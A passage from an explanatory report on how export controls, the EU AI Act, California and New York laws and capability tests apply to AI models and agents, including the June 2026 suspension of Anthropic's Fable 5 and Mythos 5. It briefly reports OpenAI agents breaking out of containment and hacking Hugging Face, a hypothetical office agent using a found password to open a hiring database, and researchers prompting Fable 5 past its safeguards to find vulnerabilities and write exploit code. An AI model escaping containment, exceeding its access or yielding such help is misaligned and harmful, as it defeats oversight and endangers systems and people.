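The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. The Chamber of Commerce rejects general "competency" because the term suggests that software has human-like abilities. It wants developers to name the clinical tasks a device should perform and test it on those, including when to hand a patient over to someone else. This would give buyers clearer information than a general pass mark, and UpDoc shows that a company can already get an insulin product cleared on such terms. An agent would have to leave any task not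 on the list to a person.

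## How do export controls treat things with both civilian and military uses?

When the office agent emailed a machining drawing to a foreign customer, it may have made an export that needed a government licence. Export law covers information as well as goods, and many of the items it covers are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A declared purpose is of limited help with these items, because a manufacturer can honestly sell a pump for dairies and the buyer can then install it in a weapons plant.

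Governments therefore use two layers of rules. Control lists describe sensitive items by their technical features. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items based on their end use or end user. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both layers for dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department has separate rules for defence articles. The European Union's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821, where Article 4 is the main catch-all.

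### What the lists cover

An entry on an export control list might specify the material of a valve or the speed of a processor. An engineer can check most such features without knowing who the buyer is, and a seller can't get an item off the list by calling it civilian. The lists also cover some of the software and technical information related to listed products.

Technical information, or "technology", is generally on the list only if it is **required** for the listed product. BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions section of the US regulations, limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz with techniques A, B and C, but can reach 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer uses all five.

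Export controls often cover parts and software only if they are **specially designed**. The US definition first covers anything that, as a result of its development, has properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part or software for use with a listed product. It then excludes several groups, including simple hardware such as screws and bolts, and parts and software developed for general use with no particular product in mind.

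So the developer's intentions matter here too, but BIS judges them by what the developer knew while designing the product, and later advertising can't change that.

### Why general-purpose models usually escape the lists

In a 2026 analysis, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that AI algorithms, training data and finished models can all count as software or technology. But basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model that uses them is controlled.

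Most general-purpose models fall outside these controls for the same reason. If a language model can help an engineer reach 399 MHz as readily as 400, it is hard to call the model peculiarly responsible for crossing the threshold. A model developed with no particular product in mind probably isn't specially designed either. Software available to anyone without restrictions is also generally exempt.

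Specialised models are easier to classify because their training data is selected and labelled for a particular task. SIPRI suggests that exporters examine this data to identify a model's purpose. Many arms producers create or commission their own data sets, which makes their models easier to recognise. Examining the data doesn't help with an off-the-shelf model that a customer later puts into a military system. SIPRI argues that controls can't cover all transfers of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

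A model with many harmless uses could still be controlled. Under BIS's definition, different products may share the same required technology, so the model could qualify if it is what lets a factory exceed a controlled threshold. Someone would have to identify that threshold and show what the model contributed. In practice, US controls on AI software have been narrow and aimed at niche models, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), and the government never enforced a January 2025 rule on model weights.

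### Catch-all controls and what an exporter must know

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the US catch-all controls to the early 1990s, when regulators wanted to keep widely available goods out of weapons programmes. Under Part 744 of the regulations, even an ordinary item needs a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that someone will use it to develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Other sections cover certain military and military-intelligence uses, and BIS also uses Part 744 to restrict exports to named organisations.

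The EU's Article 4 covers similar weapons, as well as military uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell its national authority, which decides whether the export needs a licence.

Under US rules, **knowledge** includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning others. Exporters also have to look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, and resolve their suspicions before shipping anything. For example, if a furniture shop orders precision aircraft parts, the exporter has to find out why.

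Export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on the scope of its regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a **deemed export** to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American company's AI agent could make one by sharing a controlled drawing with a foreign national who works in the same office. The rules also cover a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

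Export controls differ greatly from the AI Act and device law, which start with what the maker has declared. An exporter has to ask about each new recipient, because the answer may be different. A new use after the sale is awkward under Article 25 of the AI Act but ordinary in US export law. If a foreign factory switches a US machine from civilian to military work, that counts as a transfer even if the machine never moves, and the factory may need a licence.

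The disadvantage is the amount of checking required. A company that sells ten machine tools a year can question every buyer, but an agent may send hundreds of files in a day, and its provider may have millions of users it has never spoken to.

### "Is informed" letters

A government may know from its intelligence services that a harmless-looking buyer works for a weapons programme, while the exporter has no way to find out. BIS can therefore notify a company, orally or in writing, that a specified transaction needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. Lawyers call the written version an **"is informed" letter**. Once a company has received one, it needs the licence whatever it thinks of the buyer. If the goods are already on their way, the company must stop the shipment and obtain a licence before continuing.

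The letters are quick to issue and confidential. They usually concern specific trading partners and often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. S&P Global reports that BIS can send them without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

These features also make the letters hard for industry to predict or contest. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that some chip companies had to stop certain sales before the government announced its October 2022 chip rules, and that the Semiconductor Industry Association objected. A June 2026 letter to Anthropic, since withdrawn, was much broader than usual, covering every foreign user of two AI models.

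### An end-use rule for training AI

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) shows how an end-use rule can apply to AI. The advanced chips it covers have their own entries on the control list, but the statement is about what happens to them after delivery.

An exporter may need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that those models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rule also applies to chips the data centre already has, because a new end use counts as a transfer. It applies to Americans who support the training as well.

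The exporter has to consider which data centre will receive the chips, who will use that data centre, what model they will train and how the model will be used. Each step is harder to trace than the one before. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement, and has published warning signs for them to look for. But if the model is general-purpose, perhaps nobody has chosen its uses when the chips ship.

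BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in the same group of countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an end-use control, but the rule relies heavily on the customer's headquarters and the volume of computing, which a data centre can establish more easily than a model's future uses.

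Purpose still matters in some cases. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

### When the model writes the technical information

A chatbot may produce controlled information even if it has no controlled document to send. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing US law covers such outputs. Commerce and State Department rules both define controlled information by its content, so a specification that meets the definition is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

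The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the State Department's rules to test models from four leading US developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably be controlled under at least one category of defence article.

The tests showed that models can do this, but weren't designed to measure how often they do. Nobody checked the accuracy of the answers by making anything from them. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules. That was responsible, but it means outsiders can't check the classifications.

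One objection is that models learn largely from public text, and the rules exempt published information. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and that an answer to one user isn't itself a publication. The first point is stronger, because information that a model only repeats from a public website has already been published, however few people see the answer. The theory therefore matters most when a model goes beyond its sources.

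An export must also have an exporter, which the Commerce Department's rules define as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending. The foreign user who asks the question receives the information, so that user can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least when one company does both and keeps the model's weights private. That company can screen users and build in safeguards, even if they sometimes fail.

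The argument avoids a problem with controlling access to a whole model. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user does, however, receive a model's outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with raising the same possibility, but points out that outputs which don't exist yet may be only "potential access", which BIS does not treat as a release of technology. The theory is therefore better suited to controlling particular answers than to restricting a model because of what it might write.

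A model can't reliably classify its own answers under export controls. Experts may need hours to compare one document with the regulations, and the result depends on who will receive it. In an example from Just Security, the same information may need no licence if it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export if it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden if it goes to a Russian in Russia. The model usually can't verify what users say about their nationality and location. It would also have to establish whether anyone had already published the information.

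If developers blocked every subject the rules cover, their models would be useless for much of engineering and research. Just Security instead recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive technologies and set stricter expectations for them, because no filter will catch everything.

### The machining drawing

The office agent's task was easier in one respect, because an expert could have classified the existing drawing in advance and marked the file. The agent would then only have needed to check the mark and the customer's country. But the manufacturer may never have thought to do this. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers don't realise they may be exporters. Emailed files are also much harder for the authorities to see than goods, so enforcement depends on methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics.

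If the customer is outside the EU, the first question is whether the drawing is on a control list. Drawings can be controlled even if they don't show how the designer worked. US regulations use the term "build-to-print technology" for production information that lets a capable workshop make a part from engineering drawings without further help. A drawing of an ordinary bolt is unlikely to need a licence. But if the drawing contains the dimensions that give a listed part its controlled performance, it is required technology, and the manufacturer needs a licence however anyone has described the part or the agent.

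US law may also apply, even though the manufacturer is in Europe. If an American client supplied the drawing and its contents are subject to US rules, sending it on to a third country is a re-export.

The manufacturer is almost certainly the exporter. For electronic transfers, the EU regulation defines the exporter as the person or company that decides to transmit the technology. The agent is not a person or a company, and its provider did not decide which file went to which customer. The manufacturer connected the agent to the file store and allowed it to send mail without approval. The case against the agent's provider or the model's developer would be stronger if the agent had filled in a missing dimension itself, because some of the technology would then have come from the model.

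### Whose knowledge counts if nobody looked?

Suppose the drawing is not on any control list, but the customer's email mentions a forbidden military use. The agent processes the email and sends the drawing, and no employee reads either. A catch-all control may still apply, depending on whether the manufacturer knew about the use. The US definition of knowledge is detailed enough to show why this is hard to decide.

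One answer is to treat the company as knowing whatever its agent has processed, as if a clerk had read the email. Otherwise a company could avoid the catch-all controls by replacing its clerks with software. But the US definition refers to awareness and to facts "known to a person". A spam filter also processes every message, and it would be strange to say that a company knows everything in its spam folder. The agent is more like a clerk than a spam filter is, because it worked out what the customer wanted and acted on it, but it still isn't a person.

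The rule against wilful avoidance is a firmer basis for responsibility. If a manager puts an agent in charge of foreign orders so that nobody has to see what the customers are planning, she is avoiding the facts on purpose. The office manager, who only wanted to clear a backlog, was careless, but carelessness alone is not conscious disregard or wilful avoidance.

If she reads the agent's summary, learns that it has been sending drawings abroad, and leaves its permissions as they are, she will find it much harder to claim later that she didn't know about the risk. If she also learns that the first transfer broke the rules, US law would forbid her to continue the transaction, for instance by supplying parts to match the drawing.

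An official notice would work differently. If the authorities had written to the shared mailbox to say that exports to this customer needed a licence, the company would probably count as informed because the notice had reached it, even if the agent had filed the letter and sent the drawing anyway.

Just Security explains that the United States applies strict liability to civil export violations, so a company can be liable even if it didn't mean to break the rules. If the drawing needed a licence because it was on the list, the manufacturer can be liable even though nobody looked at it. EU countries set their own penalties, so the consequences for the manufacturer could vary by country.

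Even under strict liability, a catch-all control keeps its knowledge requirement. If the need for a licence depends on knowledge, a company that neither knew of the forbidden use nor received a notice did not break the rule by exporting without a licence. List controls work much the same whether a clerk or an agent sends a drawing. Catch-all controls, which cover uses that no list anticipates, are weaker when an agent does the work, because they often depend on somebody reading a customer's email and becoming suspicious.

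## Should the law look at what an agent can do instead of what it is for?

A rule based on capability doesn't depend on what an exporter knows about the buyer, as catch-all export controls do, or on what a provider says about its product, as the AI Act's high-risk class does. Such a rule is attractive for agents because a regulator who can't list an agent's tasks in advance may still be able to test its skills.

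Existing capability rules apply mostly to general-purpose models, not to the agents that other companies build on them. In the office example, they would bind the company that trained the language model. They would affect the agent's provider mainly through the information and restrictions it received from that company.

### The EU's upper tier for general-purpose models

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The provider of a model with **systemic risk** must also test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. It must also reduce the risks the model may pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model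 against theft.

Systemic risk here means a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could do widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because no single test could establish this, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

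The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The procedure does not depend on what the provider says the model is for.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

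- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
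- the number of registered end users.

Agents differ from chatbots in their autonomy and tools, so the entry on test results matters most here. But a model's maker only partly controls these. The language model in the office agent can read a mailbox because the agent's provider wrote the software for it and the manufacturer connected the account. The Commission could take such tools into account when it designates the model, but the designation would bind the model's maker, not the company that supplied the tools. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and adding instructions and a mail connection uses almost none.

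A voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier and lists four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories write down in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They test the model and report to the Commission's AI Office before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

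Signatories to the code must also test a model with the kind of software and tool access they expect people to use it with, so testing it as a chatbot without tools is not enough if it will run agents. They can't test it inside every customer's systems, but they can give it a simulated mailbox and file store and see what it does.

### What the Commission can now enforce

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

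Outsiders can see only part of how the Commission uses these powers. It may begin with an informal dialogue, and the Act doesn't require it to announce a request for documents. A recall would be obvious at once, but a company that changes its safeguards after an exchange of letters may never appear in a public record. The number of fines will therefore be a poor measure of enforcement, especially in the first years.

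Of the Commission's powers, the power to recall a model affects an agent's provider most directly. If the Commission withdrew the model inside the office agent, the agent would stop working or switch to another model, even if the agent itself had not broken any rules.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. As the National Law Review explains, a "frontier model" is a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company that has trained or begun training one is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has the most demanding duties.

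Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law largely leaves the content of these safety measures to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy, since companies hold much of the expertise and the state can check what they disclose. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California law does not yet set a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

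New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different test, based on the cost of training as well as computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act uses the same two thresholds as California's, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

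| Rule | Training computation | Other test | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) | Commission may designate models below the line | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Published framework and reports, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

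The revenue test has little to do with a model's capabilities. It reasonably spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train an extremely capable model and have only the basic duties in California.

Even when a model is above the capability threshold, its developer's duties may depend on a further condition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that after OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, though developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. The capability threshold determines which companies have to report, but the definition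 of an incident leaves out most of what their agents might do.

### A frontier model below the frontier line

These numbers have looked less secure since December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably less.

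A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the EU's threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties of the upper tier. The same model reaches only half the threshold in California and New York. Its developer may still be a frontier developer because of another model, but it doesn't owe a transparency report for this one, and its published framework need not cover it. One of the best AI models in the world could therefore fall outside both states' laws, even though they were written for "frontier" models. If a developer built an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would be below all three thresholds, and only a designation by the Commission could bring it into the EU's upper tier.

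A different way of counting doesn't solve the problem. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and so does Anthropic's figure, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, points out that "most" does not mean all. He thinks several of the company's Opus models are probably below 10²⁶, while the larger Fable and Mythos models may well exceed it. The laws may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models.

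The underlying cause is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one scale and uses it to estimate that the computation needed falls by roughly a factor of six per year. At that rate, a level of performance that takes *C* operations today takes *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and after about 15 months an equivalent model would fall below the EU's threshold as well. The rate is an estimate and won't stay constant, but even half that rate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

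A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and some of their models will be mediocre by the standards of the day. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the presumption becomes less accurate over time if the threshold stays the same. The Commission can amend the threshold for this reason.

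Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the best-known case for using training compute anyway. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They proposed it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Evaluations would then determine what safeguards a model needs.

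That argument supports the EU's design better than California's. A first filter should be wide, because leaving out a dangerous model means it gets no further scrutiny, which is worse than some extra paperwork for a harmless one. The EU's compute threshold is lower than the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, and the EU can also designate models below its threshold, which SB 53 does not allow. Few people would have called 10²⁶ too high in 2024, but the 2026 Claude models show that it is now too high, at least for a law meant to cover the frontier.

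California may change its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three favour counting operations. The department could recommend lowering the threshold, but at the current rate of progress it would have to keep doing so.

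Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than computation does, because a more efficient training method lowers it. But Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. These skills turn a language model into an agent, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do with a mailbox and a set of tools.

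### Measuring capability directly

A legislature could drop the proxies and regulate models that pass a certain test, such as breaking into a simulated company network. But the result depends on how the testers run the test.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that a test can understate what a model can do if it caps the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works. One of AISI's exercises, The Last Ones, is a simulated computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with an allowance of less than 30 million tokens. With a smaller allowance, a model runs out before it finishes the longest tasks, and the failure looks like a lack of skill.

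A law that used this exercise as its trigger would have to set a token budget for it. At 10 million tokens, every model AISI tested would have been below the threshold, but an attacker can spend more if the target is valuable enough. Prices also fall, so an attempt that is too expensive for most criminals when the regulator tests the model may be cheap two years later. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to test lightly. Although passing a test proves that a model has an ability, a model that fails may have it too.

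Tools also affect what an agent can do. A language model with no tools can explain how to search a file store, while the same model in the office agent can search it. If the manufacturer later adds a payment system, the agent gains abilities without any change to the model. A regulator could test every finished agent, but there are far more agents than models, and customers keep changing what theirs are connected to.

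A capability test can be run with or without a model's safeguards. Suppose a model can write working attack code but refuses to do so for ordinary users. A test without the safeguards measures what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals, while a test with them measures what customers get. Both tests are useful, and they can give opposite results for the same model. In June 2026, this difference contributed to the most dramatic use of a capability rule so far.

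### The licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced AI systems before their release. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model's cyber abilities and other risks to national security. Officials are to develop criteria for identifying "covered frontier models". The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing.

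On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answer. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said that Fable 5 offered no such special help to attackers.

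Three days later, on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. The company summarised it the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent it. It was an "is informed" letter, which normally requires a company to get a licence for particular customers. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

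Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. Press reports suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the story came from one source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

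On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't extend these exemptions to Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI began releasing its next models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, although it had received no public order to do so.

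Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It also restored Mythos 5 for the US organisations the government had approved. The interruption lasted almost three weeks for users of Fable 5, slightly longer than the headline of Bove (2026) suggests, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users got more refusals. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious failures in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

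### Could Commerce do this?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if an item is too likely to reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

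Both grounds apply only to items that the regulations cover. An AI model as such was a new kind of item. The January 2025 rule that the government never enforced would have controlled model *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Fable 5 users never receive the weights. The export regulations include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that reference to at least 1996, long before today's AI. Technology must also be "required" for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't identify such an item.

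The stronger doubt concerns remote access, which BIS had generally not treated as an export in its advisory opinions on cloud software. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the agency authority over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS needed that power. Legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill isn't conclusive, but the bill and BIS's own advice together make the letter hard to defend.

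The scope was also unusual. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mythos 5's capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about them. The section is a much weaker basis for requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant or a Japanese schoolteacher.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with offices and staff in Canada, had used Fable 5 and said that losing it had seriously affected its business. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the court to set the directive aside and forbid its enforcement, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls within days of the filing. American courts normally dismiss a case when there is no longer an order to block, although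 they may continue if the government could easily do the same thing again.

BIS regulated remote access in its November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centres, but the rule doesn't settle whether asking a finished model a question counts as an export. The main legal issue from June is therefore still open.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, another letter like the one in June might cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, which would make it easier for the government to send such a letter.

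### New abilities, or any dangerous ability?

Hoefer distinguishes two theories the government might have acted on. Under an **incremental-risk** theory, it should control a model only if the model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a **capability-based** theory, it should control any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are widely available.

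Anthropic argued that attackers could get the same help from other models. It tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report, and less capable ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, blocking Fable 5 deprived defenders and ordinary customers of a useful product without keeping anything from attackers. Anthropic added that no company can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

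Supporters of capability-based regulation reply that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. There may be no proof that a model offers attackers something new until they have used it. An official who hears that people can get round the safeguards on the world's best hacking model doesn't know whether the bypass is trivial or the beginning of something worse, and a wrong guess could do serious harm. This is a respectable reason for a short emergency pause, but a weaker one for keeping the models offline for weeks after testers have compared them with their competitors, especially without a published standard.

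Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 complicates its argument. If that model was better than any other at exploiting software, it met the incremental test. Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards, so the case for leaving it alone depended on how well those safeguards worked. The comparison with weaker models shows that this bypass unlocked nothing that those models couldn't already do, but the next bypass might unlock more. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

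The January 2025 weights rule took the incremental approach. It exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public ones, so it would have covered fewer models as open models improved. This approach requires someone to keep comparing models from around the world. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise for this and expects them to drift towards the capability-based theory because it is easier to administer. He also points out that there is no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

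Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the abilities that worry it and publish them in a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates how serious a bypass is by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skilled work is still needed, and how easily others could discover it. The scale would at least have given both sides common terms in June. But Anthropic would benefit from a scale that starts by comparing its model with everyone else's, and a government that holds the capability-based view would give that comparison less weight.

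The partial release shows a limit of regulating by capability alone. The more dangerous version of the model became available again on 26 June, before the safer one, because the government could name the organisations that would use it. Commerce had started from what the models could do, but it could not use that alone to distinguish a bank's security team from hackers trying to rob the bank, so it resolved the problem for Mythos 5 by deciding who could be trusted with it.

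### Ability and the office agent

These thresholds would do little to address the ranking of job applicants. Suppose the office agent runs on a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer has to examine whether the model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control, and may have to consider fundamental rights if a harm could spread across the EU. These duties do not require the developer to check whether one metal-parts firm has rejected an applicant because of her age.

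A stronger model might compare applications with the job advertisement more accurately, and it might also be better at working out an applicant's age from a school-leaving date. Discrimination law determines whether the employer may use that information, and the fairness of the ranking depends on what the job requires and how the manager uses the list. An applicant could also lose the job because of an equally unlawful ranking from a small, outdated model below every threshold.

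In the insulin case, a capability threshold could even make the employee less safe. A model that calculates doses correctly and notices an implausible glucose reading is safer for the employee than one that can't. A rule that imposed its heaviest duties on the better model would give the agent's provider a reason to use the worse one. The provider needs a *minimum* standard of competence, like the tests the FDA is considering for medical devices. The AI Act's upper tier and SB 53 instead impose duties on models because they are highly capable.

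Emailing the machining drawing took hardly any capability. Ordinary mail programs have been able to attach files for decades, and that is enough to export controlled technology. Whether the export needed a licence depended on the drawing and the customer.

Capability rules are more useful when the agent finds a password in the shared files and opens the hiring database on its own. The model's developer can test for this problem without foreseeing this particular database. It can leave passwords in a simulated office, give the model a routine task, and record how often the model uses them and whether it can get past ordinary access controls. The AI Act's upper tier and the Code of Practice give the developer a reason to run such tests before release, and the results would be worth sharing with every company that builds an agent on the model.

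A test of what an agent can do would also have to cover what its underlying model tends to do. A model that can use a stolen password but almost never does so without permission is a much better basis for an office agent than a slightly less skilled one that tries every password it finds. A threshold based on training computation can't distinguish between the two. The Code of Practice lists a model's tendencies separately from its capabilities as possible sources of risk.

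## Can technical limits keep an agent within its declared purpose?

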